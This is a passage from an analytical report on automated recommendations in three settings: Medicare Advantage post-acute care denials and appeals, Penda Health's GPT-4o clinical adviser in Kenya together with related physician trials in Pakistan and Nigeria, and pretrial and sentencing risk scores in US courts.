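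The figures for nursing facilities are more extreme. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* covers admission requests made to 19 insurers in June 2024. Of every 1,000 requests, the insurers denied 120. Patients and providers appealed about 22 of those denials and won about 21, so 99 stood. NaviHealth processed half of the requests and denied 14%, compared with 11% when insurers processed requests themselves. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed.

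The inspector general studied admissions, and UnitedHealth says coordinators stopped using nH Predict for those decisions in May 2023, so it would be a mistake to read 97% as the tool's error rate. NaviHealth also denied 73% of requests for long-term acute care hospitals and 68% of requests for inpatient rehabilitation, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*, and the company says it does not use nH Predict for either. If so, naviHealth can produce high denial rates without the software. The inspector general's concern was whether insurers train and supervise their contractors properly.

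### Appealing against the clock

A patient who wants to contest a denial has up to five levels of appeal. She first asks the insurer to reconsider, normally within 65 days of the notice. If she has not yet received the care, her physician can file this appeal for her, and the insurer has 30 days to answer, or 72 hours if the case is urgent. If the insurer upholds the denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. She must then file a new request for each further appeal, first with an administrative law judge, then with the Medicare Appeals Council and finally with a federal court. The judge and the court hear only disputes above a minimum sum.

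A patient already in a nursing facility can use a faster appeal process but has much less time to file. She must receive notice at least two days before cover ends, and to appeal she must contact an outside reviewer by noon on the day before it ends. According to UnitedHealth's memorandum, she receives a detailed explanation only if she appeals, so she has to decide whether to appeal before she learns the full reasons for the decision. If she stays and loses the appeal, she owes the facility for the days after cover ended.

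Patients' health explains much of the low appeal rate, since they are often old, ill and recovering from surgery or a stroke. Sun Knowledge's *Medicare Advantage Prior Authorizations Surge Amid New CMS Rules and Legislative Reforms* cites a KFF survey in which many people did not know how to file an appeal. Physicians and facilities know the procedure better, but appeals take up their time too. Winning an appeal may not end the dispute. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2024), patients suing UnitedHealth argue that the company routinely issues new denials after earlier ones, making further appeals futile.

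Members lose time even when their appeal succeeds. KFF reports that an initial denial delayed admission to post-acute care by five to six days on average. Many members pay a daily charge while they wait in hospital, and a reversal does not restore the days of rehabilitation they missed.

### The lawsuit against UnitedHealth

The families of two deceased members filed *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* in November 2023, and other patients have joined the case. They allege that the company used nH Predict in place of physicians, overrode patients' doctors and expected few members to appeal, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit*. InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial* reports that they also allege the company knew the tool had a "90% error rate". If that figure comes from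 reversed appeals, it has the same weakness as the last row in the table.

None of the plaintiffs had completed every level of appeal, which the Medicare Act normally requires before a court can hear a case. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim waived the requirement because further appeals would be futile and the patients had suffered irreparable injury, as Snowbeck reported in *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*. Courts elsewhere may not follow his ruling. In a similar case in Kentucky, Humana argues in *Defendants' Response to Plaintiffs' Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2025) that 25 years of precedent in the state's federal circuit rule out such a waiver.

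Judge Tunheim severely narrowed the case when he granted the waiver. He held that the Medicare Act displaces most of the plaintiffs' state-law claims, and he allowed only those based on their insurance contracts. The remaining question is whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The court could therefore rule for either side without deciding whether any patient needed more care.

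In the lawsuit, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) of 9 March requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, what its designers wanted it to achieve and whether they meant it to replace physicians. The company must also disclose the work of its internal AI review board and the performance targets and pay of the staff who make these recommendations. The magistrate judge did not require it to disclose the data, rules, source code or medical guidelines behind the tool, so the plaintiffs may learn what the developers intended but be unable to test the tool itself.

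The same order cites an October 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The finding supports the plaintiffs' suspicion, but it cannot separate the software's effect from that of naviHealth's staff and procedures, which were introduced at the same time.

A decision on the disputed denials, which date from 2022 to March 2024, is still far off. In September 2026 the magistrate judge allowed UnitedHealth to add another defence, the filed-rate doctrine, which limits challenges to prices that a company has filed with a regulator. This defence matters because the plaintiffs want compensation for premiums that they say were too high for the service they received (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave*, 2026). The court's *Order Amending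 Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) set a trial-ready date of December 2027, and the judge has since extended one deadline and asked the parties to propose new dates for others. The Georgetown Litigation Tracker, which lists filings up to 18 September 2026, shows no certified class and no judgment.

### Rules that require a physician

Federal regulators acted sooner than the courts. Since the 2024 plan year, Medicare Advantage insurers have had to apply the same coverage criteria as traditional Medicare. In February 2024, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, told insurers that they may use software to help predict a length of stay, but that they must assess the individual patient and may not end post-acute care based on the prediction alone.

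Little evidence suggests that these rules reduced wrongful denials. The overall denial rate rose from 6.4% in 2023 to 7.7% in 2024, and the inspector general's figures on nursing facilities come from June 2024, when the rules were already in force. Because there is no comparison group, nobody can tell whether the rate would have risen further without the rules.

Artificer Health's *The Federal AI Prior Authorization Paradox* describes a Washington State law that forbids insurers to deny authorisation solely on the basis of AI and requires a licensed practitioner to decide. Texas, Arizona and Maryland have similar laws. These laws are unlikely to help many Medicare Advantage members, because the Medicare Act overrides most state regulation of these plans. UnitedHealth also says that a physician already makes every medical denial at naviHealth, as such laws would require. A physician's signature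 protects the patient only if the physician has the time, the records and the freedom to disagree, and the state laws as described do not guarantee these.

### Medicare's own trial

On 1 January 2026, CMS began testing AI-assisted authorisation in traditional Medicare. The WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) trial runs in six states and covers selected services, including skin substitutes for wounds and implanted nerve stimulators. Private companies process the requests, each with its own proprietary algorithm, and CMS has declined to disclose details of the logic in at least one of these algorithms, according to Bloomberg Government's *Medicare AI Pilot Program's Lack of Details Worries Critics*. The agency says that licensed clinicians will finalise any denial and that patients can appeal.

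The companies earn a percentage of the savings, which gives them a motive to deny. CMS does not expect them to act on it, because it will monitor denials and can cut a company's payments or remove it from the trial, as DLA Piper (2026) explains. That safeguard depends on CMS finding wrongful denials that patients have not appealed.

In early results from Texas, the companies first approved about 62% of requests, and the rate rose to 84% after physicians reviewed the rest, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*, which relays reporting by *The Washington Post*. Physician review thus changed the answer for 22 of every 100 requests, while appeals in Medicare Advantage changed it for fewer than one in 100. The services differ, and the Texas figures cover only a short period, but the contrast suggests that review can correct many more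 decisions when patients don't have to ask for it. The Texas figures also suggest that the first stage refuses many requests that a physician would approve.

Reviewing more cases takes time. CMS says the companies should answer within 72 hours, but the digital rights group EFF obtained records showing that many answers came later and that one request went unanswered for 83 days. The trial also faces a lawsuit filed in March 2026 and possible repeal.

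### Whether the right protects those who do not use it

The right to appeal helped the patients who won the 380,000 reversals in 2024. It could also help others if the prospect of an appeal made insurers more careful, but they have only a weak incentive to be. Suppose an insurer wrongly denies 100 nursing-facility stays at $16,000 each, the average payment in traditional Medicare in 2023. At the rates the inspector general found, patients would appeal 18 of the denials and win 17. The insurer would then pay only what it already owed for those 17 stays. It would avoid paying about $1.3 million for the other 83, less the cost of any care those patients receive instead.

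Independent review seems to influence insurers once someone has appealed. Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials in 2025, compared with 47% in Medicaid managed care (plans for people with low incomes) and 43% on the federal insurance marketplace. Neither of those two programs automatically sends upheld denials to an outside reviewer. The inspector general has suggested that automatic review leads Medicare Advantage insurers to examine appeals more closely. They have less reason to examine the initial request closely, because they can expect most patients to accept a denial.

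Regulators could change that by treating a high reversal rate as a reason to investigate the original denials. In 2026 the inspector general recommended that CMS do this for nursing facilities, and that it regularly collect data on each request, including the service and the contractor. CMS now routinely collects only totals for each insurance contract, which don't show whether the reversals come from one service or one contractor. It neither accepted nor rejected the recommendations, but it is testing more detailed reporting this year and expects to require it from all plans in 2027.

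## AI advice to clinicians in Kenya and Pakistan

Hospitals and insurers in the United States left many wrong recommendations uncorrected despite the country's strong public institutions. In Nairobi, a private clinic company gave its staff an AI adviser that Kenya's medical device regulator considers outside its scope. If AI advice helps only where public institutions are already strong, we would expect the tool to have done little good there, or some harm.

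The company Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics with more than 1,000 visits a day. Instead of a physician, patients usually see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year supervised internship. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, while the average in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, is 3.9. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes how Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, took a baby's fever and stuffy nose for a cold. An alert about his heart rate prompted her to listen to his chest, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect. Her team may see five or six patients an hour, often with no specialist to consult.

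### How AI Consult checks a visit

Penda's tool, AI Consult, works inside the patient's electronic record and uses GPT-4o, a large language model made by OpenAI. When a clinician finishes a key field, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, and moves on, the software sends the model the notes so far, with instructions that summarise treatment guidelines, describe Penda's clinics and give sample answers. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action, in under three seconds on average (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*).

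A green signal means the software found no problems. A yellow signal shows a ringing bell icon, which the clinician may ignore. A red signal opens a window that she must acknowledge before continuing, but she may keep her decision. If she changes it, the software checks the record again. An earlier 2024 version gave advice only when clinicians asked for it, and they used it in about 60% of visits.

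### Fewer errors in the notes

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic. The study covered 39,849 visits with 106 clinicians in 15 clinics. For clinicians without access, the software recorded its warnings without showing them. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing who had used the tool.

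| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction from March, with coaching |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking and examination | 17% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% (not significant) | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% (not significant) | 13% |

These are relative reductions. The published figures imply that, from March, about 35% of visits without the tool had a diagnostic error, compared with 29% of visits with it. For treatment errors, the shares were about 57% without the tool and 49% with it. The physicians on the panel that judged these errors often disagreed. When two of them rated the same visit, their agreement on whether the treatment contained an error was 0.22, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because they did not know which clinicians had the tool, their disagreement is more likely to have made a real difference look smaller than to have created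 a false one.

Patients' reports showed no clear benefit. When Penda telephoned them eight days later, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered.

OpenAI had a commercial interest in the result. It paid for the study, selected the physicians who rated the visits, and took part in the analysis and reporting. Seven of the 18 authors worked there. Random assignment and blind rating limit how much its involvement could have biased the error counts, but it could have affected which results the paper emphasised.

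### A trial of patient outcomes

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes a later, more independent trial. The Gates Foundation paid for it and PATH, a global health nonprofit, sponsored it. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the trial's design, analysis or publication.

The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. They counted a case as a treatment failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Six Kenyan family physicians judged the cases without knowing which group the patient was in.

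Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinician had the tool and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinician did not. The two groups came from different mixes of clinics. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher). So the trial did not show that the tool helped patients, though serious harm on average is unlikely.

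The trial was designed to detect a halving of failures, so it could have missed a smaller benefit. A co-author, Bilal Mateen of PATH, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. The trial also began four days after the first study ended, in the same network of clinics. Some clinicians in the comparison group may have used the tool that spring and kept habits they learned from it, which would make its measured effect smaller.

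Clinicians' notes improved with the tool. In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds that the Kenyan panel would call a diagnosis or treatment plan appropriate were about 1.7 times as high when clinicians had the tool. But those clinicians were no better at prescribing antibiotics correctly for fever, diagnosing high blood pressure or recognising malnutrition in children.

### What Penda supplied and what Kenya supplied

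In the first month of the 2025 study, clinicians had the software and some training but no coaching. At the start, about 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red warning unresolved, so clinicians who could see the warnings acted on few of them. Some warnings did not appear reliably. An infant with low oxygen died that month after the model produced several red warnings, which the clinician may never have seen.

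Penda then began to manage the tool's use. Its clinical leaders could see the notes, the model's response and the final record for more than 8,000 model calls a day. They calculated how often each clinician left a visit in red, told clinicians how they ranked among their colleagues, and arranged for respected peers to coach them. The share of visits left in red fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. Coaching may not account for the whole drop, because Penda had also sped up the software and rewritten the instructions that determine when a warning turns red.

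Kenyan public bodies supplied other safeguards. The Ministry of Health, the Digital Health Agency and Nairobi County approved the 2025 study, the national research commission licensed it, and an ethics committee at Amref Health Africa reviewed it. Clinical officers must register with a professional council, data protection law covers patients' records, and national guidelines gave the model a standard to apply. The later trial had an independent safety board that could recommend stopping it. But the Pharmacy and Poisons Board, which regulates medical devices, decided that AI Consult was outside its scope, so the tool had no equivalent of a device review, and approval for a study lapses when the study ends.

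In Kenya, Penda, a private organisation, did much of the work that regulators and auditors would do under the institutional argument. It tested the tool on its own patients and recorded each warning and response, which is more than many American hospitals did with the sepsis model. It did this within a public framework of professional registration and research ethics. The case therefore does not show that institutions are unnecessary, but it does count against the narrower claim that a country needs a strong public regulator of medical software before clinicians can use such advice safely.

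Penda's own checks were not independent enough. Its quality team audited 100 cases from the 2024 version and found no unsafe advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), which has the same lead author as the later trial, reports that a panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024. The panel judged that the model had given actively harmful advice in 115 visits (7.8%), and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final notes. At that rate, a random sample of 100 cases would contain no harmful advice only about once in 3,000 tries. The two teams probably applied different standards, unless the tool or the cases had changed. Penda staff co-wrote the second review, so the company was willing to publish unwelcome results, but another clinic chain could refuse such a review.

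Patients had little power to correct mistakes. Any member of Penda's staff could file a safety report, and clinicians could mark a response as unhelpful, but a patient has no easy way to know that a prescription is wrong. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines later sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Patients may have been pleased to leave with the drugs they expected. A clinic may therefore lose fewer customers by prescribing badly, so competition is a poor substitute for medical audit.

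### Good advice ignored and bad advice followed

The Kenyan panel in the later trial also examined 1,000 red warnings. It rated 92% of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel considered the clinicians' response justified in only 28% of cases. Since almost all the warnings were sound, the clinicians' usual mistake must have been to disregard some or all of the good advice they received.

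Experiments in Pakistan show that language models can both help physicians and mislead them. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports a trial in which 60 licensed physicians were trained to use AI and then tested on written cases between December 2024 and May 2025. Those with access to GPT-4o scored about 71% on average, and those with only conventional resources scored about 43%. An American trial published in 2024, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found almost no gain, with median scores of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The difference may be due to the Pakistani physicians' training, their lower starting point, or both.

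Another Pakistani trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested how incorrect AI advice affects physicians' diagnoses. In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could choose whether to use the AI advice. Half were offered GPT-4o's unaltered recommendations, and the other half were offered recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

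| | Sound advice in all six cases | Wrong advice in three of six | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the wrong advice lowered reasoning scores by about 28 points in each case where it appeared. The trial had no group without AI, so it is unclear whether physicians given wrong advice did worse than they would have done alone. Errors were also far more common than the panels found at Penda. Still, the result shows that a course in critical evaluation did not protect physicians from automation bias.

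Citing sources for the advice may make the problem worse. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), a model raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 70.8% to 82.6%. Citations that seemed to support the model's advice made physicians more willing to accept it, whether or not it was right. With such a citation, physicians who had disagreed with correct advice adopted it 77% of the time, up from 34%, but they resisted incorrect advice only 35% of the time, down from 92%. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) designed another Pakistani trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, of a different aid. It shows physicians how accurate the model usually is and colour-codes the confidence they should have in each answer. This can help only if the colours are reliable, which somebody has to test.

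### Better notes without better care in Nigeria

Reviewers who read only the notes may overestimate how much a tool helps. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. In 660 visits, community health workers with a three-year diploma examined a patient, wrote a care plan and revised it after receiving comments from a language model. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and later compared the original and revised plans without knowing which was which. The researchers also offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia.

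The health workers liked the advice and changed their prescriptions in 54% of cases. Academic physicians who read the notes afterwards preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had met the patients saw little or no improvement. The revised plans would have led to fewer negative malaria tests but more negative tests for urinary infection and anaemia, and did not detect significantly more disease. Health workers followed about a third of the model's recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's.

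This weakens the evidence from Nairobi, because both Penda studies judged errors from clinicians' notes, and AI Consult encourages clinicians to write fuller ones. By the end of the 2025 study, notes by clinicians with the tool were about a fifth longer. A more complete note can make the same care look better. The comparison with Nigeria is imperfect, because Penda had spent months adapting its tool and the Nigerian clinics used a prototype. Still, the Nigerian result fits the randomised trial, in which better notes did not measurably improve patients' health.

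Part of the difficulty is that models learn mostly from material produced in rich countries. Early versions of AI Consult recommended tests that Penda's clinics could not perform, and clinicians later requested advice based on Kenyan guidelines and locally available drugs. The World Bank's World Development Report, *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), suggests that the Nigerian tool also lacked information about local and seasonal disease. In addition, the model had only the health worker's notes to work from. But when Abaluck and colleagues gave it the symptoms the physician had recorded, its advice closed only a small part of the gap between the two plans, so incomplete notes were only part of the problem.

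Other results are more favourable to imported models. In Rwanda, *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (2026) found that models' answers were rated above those of local clinicians, even in Kinyarwanda, and cost less than a five-hundredth as much. That study compared the quality of answers, while another Rwandan study, described by the World Bank, required models to make referral decisions from recordings of real consultations. Nearly a quarter of those recordings were inaudible or incomplete.

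### The cost of waiting for evidence

The World Bank calls language models in frontline care "not yet a priority" for poorer countries. It cites a search of more than 280,000 papers, which found nearly 10,000 studies of AI in health care. Only 57 tested a tool for frontline care with real providers and patients' data in a low-resource setting. Of those, 17 measured a causal effect on patients' health or on the quality, quantity or cost of care, so the number that measured patients' health may be smaller.

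Waiting for better evidence can harm patients where doctors are scarce. The best estimate from the Kenyan trial is five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. Across Penda's 400,000 annual visits, that would mean 2,000 fewer failures a year, with a range from 5,200 fewer to 400 more. The model costs four cents per patient, or about $16,000 a year for all those visits, excluding coaches and managers. A clinic company could reasonably decide to use it despite the uncertainty, provided it keeps watching for harm. A health ministry has a harder decision because it would also have to pay for computers, connections and supervision in clinics that lack them, and the same money could buy something with proven benefits.

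One such alternative is AI that reads medical images. Low-income countries have about one radiologist per million people, compared with 104 in rich countries. The World Health Organization has recommended software for detecting tuberculosis on chest X-rays since 2021, and by 2025 several commercial products had passed its independent tests. A country without a capable device regulator can therefore rely on another institution's validation, though it still has to check whether the software is worth using locally. An Indian government assessment found such software more accurate and cheaper than human readers, but in Nigerian screening camps that used portable machines, the software found only eight additional cases and raised costs significantly.

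The argument for using AI where institutions are weak is that a clinic with no doctor has more errors to prevent. Agweyu and colleagues similarly suggest that Penda's high standards left less room for improvement than other clinics would have. But Penda also had electronic records, a quality team and managers who followed up on ignored warnings, and most clinics with more room for improvement probably lack these. Nobody has yet compared the same tool in clinics with and without that support. The Nigerian study cannot substitute for that comparison, because its clinics were also private and better staffed than typical public ones. A trial in ordinary public clinics, with coaching in half of them, would show how much of the benefit depends on the organisation around the software.

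## Risk scores for judges in American courts

A defendant in an American court has protections that a patient at a Nairobi clinic lacks, including a lawyer, a judge who must give reasons and a higher court that can reverse the judge. If institutions make automated recommendations trustworthy, the effect should be visible in these courts. The evidence on what happens when professionals override a recommendation is also unusually good in courts, where researchers have run a randomised trial and analysed thousands of recorded decisions.

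Judges see risk scores at two stages. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home to await trial, and a pretrial score estimates the risk that he will miss a court date or commit a crime in the meantime. After a conviction, a sentencing score estimates the risk that he will offend again.

### How a number reaches the judge

Almost all of these tools are weighted checklists, according to *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019). Developers search old court and police records for facts that predict later offending, such as age and earlier convictions, and assign points to each. A person's score is the total. More complex methods may add little. Stevenson and Doleac cite research in which a rule based only on age and past missed court dates predicted future missed dates almost as well as machine learning models with 64 inputs.

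*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a mid-Atlantic city where a defendant can receive up to 73 points for the risk of missing court and up to 30 for the risk of a new arrest. The software converts each total to a score from 1 to 6. About 16% of defendants score 6 for new arrests, which triggers a recommendation to detain them. The judge reads the scores and the recommendation in a report that also gives facts the formula doesn't use, such as the defendant's race, address and exact charges.

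Virginia's sentencing tool gives the judge less information. A probation officer or prosecutor fills in a worksheet and, if a nonviolent offender's total is below a cutoff, ticks a box on the cover page that recommends an alternative to the usual jail or prison term. To see the total, the judge has to look through the pages behind the cover.

A risk tool's recommendation can affect judges' decisions separately from its prediction. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive a recommendation, and found that a lenient recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. One possible reason is that a judge who releases a defendant on the tool's advice can expect less blame if the defendant commits a crime.

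### State v. Loomis

Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The background report for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool made by Northpointe. COMPAS uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to produce three risk scores from 1 to 10, for offending before trial, offending in general and violent offending. Loomis scored high on all three. The judge cited the scores, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, when he ruled out probation. Yet the report included a warning that the scores were "not intended to determine the severity of the sentence" or whether an offender goes to prison.

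Loomis appealed, arguing that the constitution entitles a defendant to a sentence based on accurate information. He could not check the accuracy of his scores, because Northpointe treated the weights and the method of calculation as a trade secret. His expert witness testified that the court did not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. Loomis also objected that the scores described groups instead of him, and that they took account of his sex.

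The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis in *State v. Loomis* (2016). The majority noted that his report listed 21 questions and answers about his record, such as how often police had arrested him (12 times), and that he could have corrected any mistakes. The judge had seen the same report, and Loomis was free to argue that other facts showed the scores were wrong. The court accepted the use of sex because men reoffend more often than women, so a tool that ignored sex would produce inaccurate scores for both. The majority also relied on the sentencing judge's later statement that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS.

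Evidence for COMPAS's accuracy was mixed. New York had tested it and was satisfied. A 2007 California study could not recommend it for individuals, and a second in 2010 found that the general scale met the conventional standard of accuracy but the violence scale did not. Wisconsin had chosen COMPAS for its whole prison and probation system in 2012 and still had not validated it on its own population, much as American hospitals started using the sepsis model without testing it locally.

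The court therefore set limits. A judge may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, may not treat them as decisive on whether he can live safely under supervision, and must give independent reasons for the sentence. Every report with COMPAS scores must warn the judge that:

- the company keeps the weights and calculations secret
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals
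- some studies suggest that the tool rates minority offenders too high
- nobody has validated it for Wisconsin, and any such tool needs regular checks as populations change
- its developers did not design it for sentencing.

Freeman (2016) argues in *Algorithmic Injustice* that the court failed to protect Loomis's right to due process. The objection to the warnings is that they caution the judge but give the defendant no information with which to challenge the score. Loomis could check that he had 12 arrests but not how much they had raised his score, so he could not show that the formula gave them too much weight. The judge could not correct for this either, because the warnings do not include the size of the errors or whether a particular defendant's score is likely to be too high. European law goes further by giving people a right to reasons for some automated decisions.

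The limits are also difficult to enforce. A judge may not use the score to decide whether a defendant goes to prison, but may use it to help assess whether he can live safely in the community, and that assessment often determines whether he goes to prison. If the judge then says the score made no difference, an appeal court can hardly prove otherwise. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote in a separate opinion that the court had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS works and received few answers. The court had also refused Northpointe's request to file a brief on the subject. She wanted judges to assess the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record, which would at least give a defendant something specific to dispute.

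The majority's best defence is that many decisions in criminal justice would otherwise rest on a judge's intuition, and nobody can inspect how a judge weighs the factors either. Publishing the formula would also solve only part of the problem. Governments, universities and foundations usually publish the weights of the tools they develop, but a defendant still needs data and an expert to show that those weights are wrong.

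### The randomised trial in Dane County

One such public tool is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which the foundation Arnold Ventures paid to develop. It uses a defendant's age, current charge and criminal history to score the risk of missing court and the risk of committing a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and to produce a warning flag for violent crime. A second formula combines these results with local policy to recommend either cash bail, which the defendant must pay to go free, or a signature bond, which requires no payment.

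Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the PSA before deciding whether it worked. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, chance determined whether the court official who decides on bail, called a commissioner, would see the assessment at a defendant's first hearing. The lawyers on both sides saw it in the same half of cases. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, found that commissioners moved modestly towards its recommendations. For defendants with a score of 5 for new crime, their decisions were:

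| Decision | PSA available | PSA not available |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 45% | 58% |
| Cash bail of up to $500 | 30% | 19% |
| Higher cash bail | 25% | 23% |

The changes had no detectable effect on defendants' outcomes. Among all defendants, 28% of those with an assessment and 27% of those without one engaged in new criminal activity before their cases ended. There was also no significant difference in violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial disparities. Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The PSA separated risky from safe defendants poorly in Dane County, where people with high and low scores missed court at similar rates. Bail also seemed to change the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants, so even perfect predictions could have changed few outcomes.

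In another analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) tested whether the PSA helped the commissioner make fewer mistakes. This is hard to measure because nobody can know whether a defendant who received cash bail would have offended without it. The researchers got around the problem by using the trial's random assignment, which should give both halves about the same share of people who would offend if released without payment. If fewer released defendants offend in one half, the commissioner must have set cash bail for more of the would-be offenders there. The researchers can therefore measure the difference in mistakes between the two halves without knowing the total in either.

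In interim data on 1,891 cases, they found no significant difference. The commissioner disagreed with the PSA's recommendation in 30% of cases without seeing it, and still in about 25% after seeing it. When the two disagreed, the PSA was usually harsher. In the half of cases where the commissioner had not seen it, the PSA recommended cash bail for 195 people who received a signature bond, and a signature bond for 89 who received cash bail. No court let the PSA decide alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated upper and lower bounds for how it would have done. It would have imposed more unnecessary bail than the commissioner did, without clearly reducing the number of offenders released. Llama 3, a language model from 2024, was also harsher than the commissioner when given the same facts.

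Whether the commissioner or the PSA is preferable depends partly on how bad one considers each kind of error. For missed court dates, the data support preferring the commissioner if one unnecessary bail order is considered at least 1.63 times as bad as one wrongly lenient decision. For violent crime, the ratio need only be 0.35. Below these ratios the data do not show which is better, and they do not support preferring the PSA at any ratio from 0.01 to 100.

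*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an early analysis of the same trial by Kosuke Imai and colleagues, found only suggestive evidence that the PSA made decisions more lenient for women at all levels of risk and stricter for high-risk men. An average effect near zero may therefore reflect gains for some defendants offset by losses for others.

### Sentencing in Virginia

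Virginia created its score for a different purpose, to free prison beds. When it abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime in 1994, it also set a goal of diverting 25% of nonviolent offenders from jail and prison. Its sentencing commission developed a checklist from the records of 1,500 offenders and introduced it statewide in July 2002.

Stevenson and Doleac first compared people whose scores fell just on either side of the cutoff. The two groups were alike in most respects, but only one had the box recommending diversion ticked. People in that group were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. So judges did pay attention to the recommendation, though they diverted fewer than half of the people who received it.

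The second comparison tested whether the system as a whole had improved. The researchers measured how sentences and reoffending changed after 2002 among offenders eligible for the score, and subtracted the change among ineligible offenders. Overall incarceration stayed the same, because longer sentences for high scorers offset shorter ones for low scorers. The researchers found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. The journal version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), reports no detectable gain in public safety or reduction in incarceration.

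Much of the explanation is how judges treated young defendants. The tool gives them higher risk scores because young people reoffend more, but judges traditionally regard youth as a reason for mercy. The score increased young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older ones, and the increase would have been 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. By overriding the tool, judges gave up some of its potential to prevent crime but protected a group that the law has long considered less blameworthy. That potential was limited in any case, since even a purpose-built model explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending.

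Statewide, the score had no detectable effect on the gap between black and white defendants, but the gap grew in the courts where judges seemed to respond to the score most. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were also more likely to be lenient with a high-scoring white defendant than with a black defendant who had the same score.

### When judges overrule the algorithm

Angelova and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on overrides. Their data cover 37,855 bail cases and 62 judges from October 2016 to March 2020. The judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain.

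A judge may override the algorithm because she wants to release more people than its designers did, or because she disagrees about who is dangerous. To isolate the second reason, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate, counting a missed court date or a new arrest as misconduct. If she released 80 of 100 defendants, they compared the misconduct of those 80 with the misconduct they would expect from the 80 with the lowest scores.

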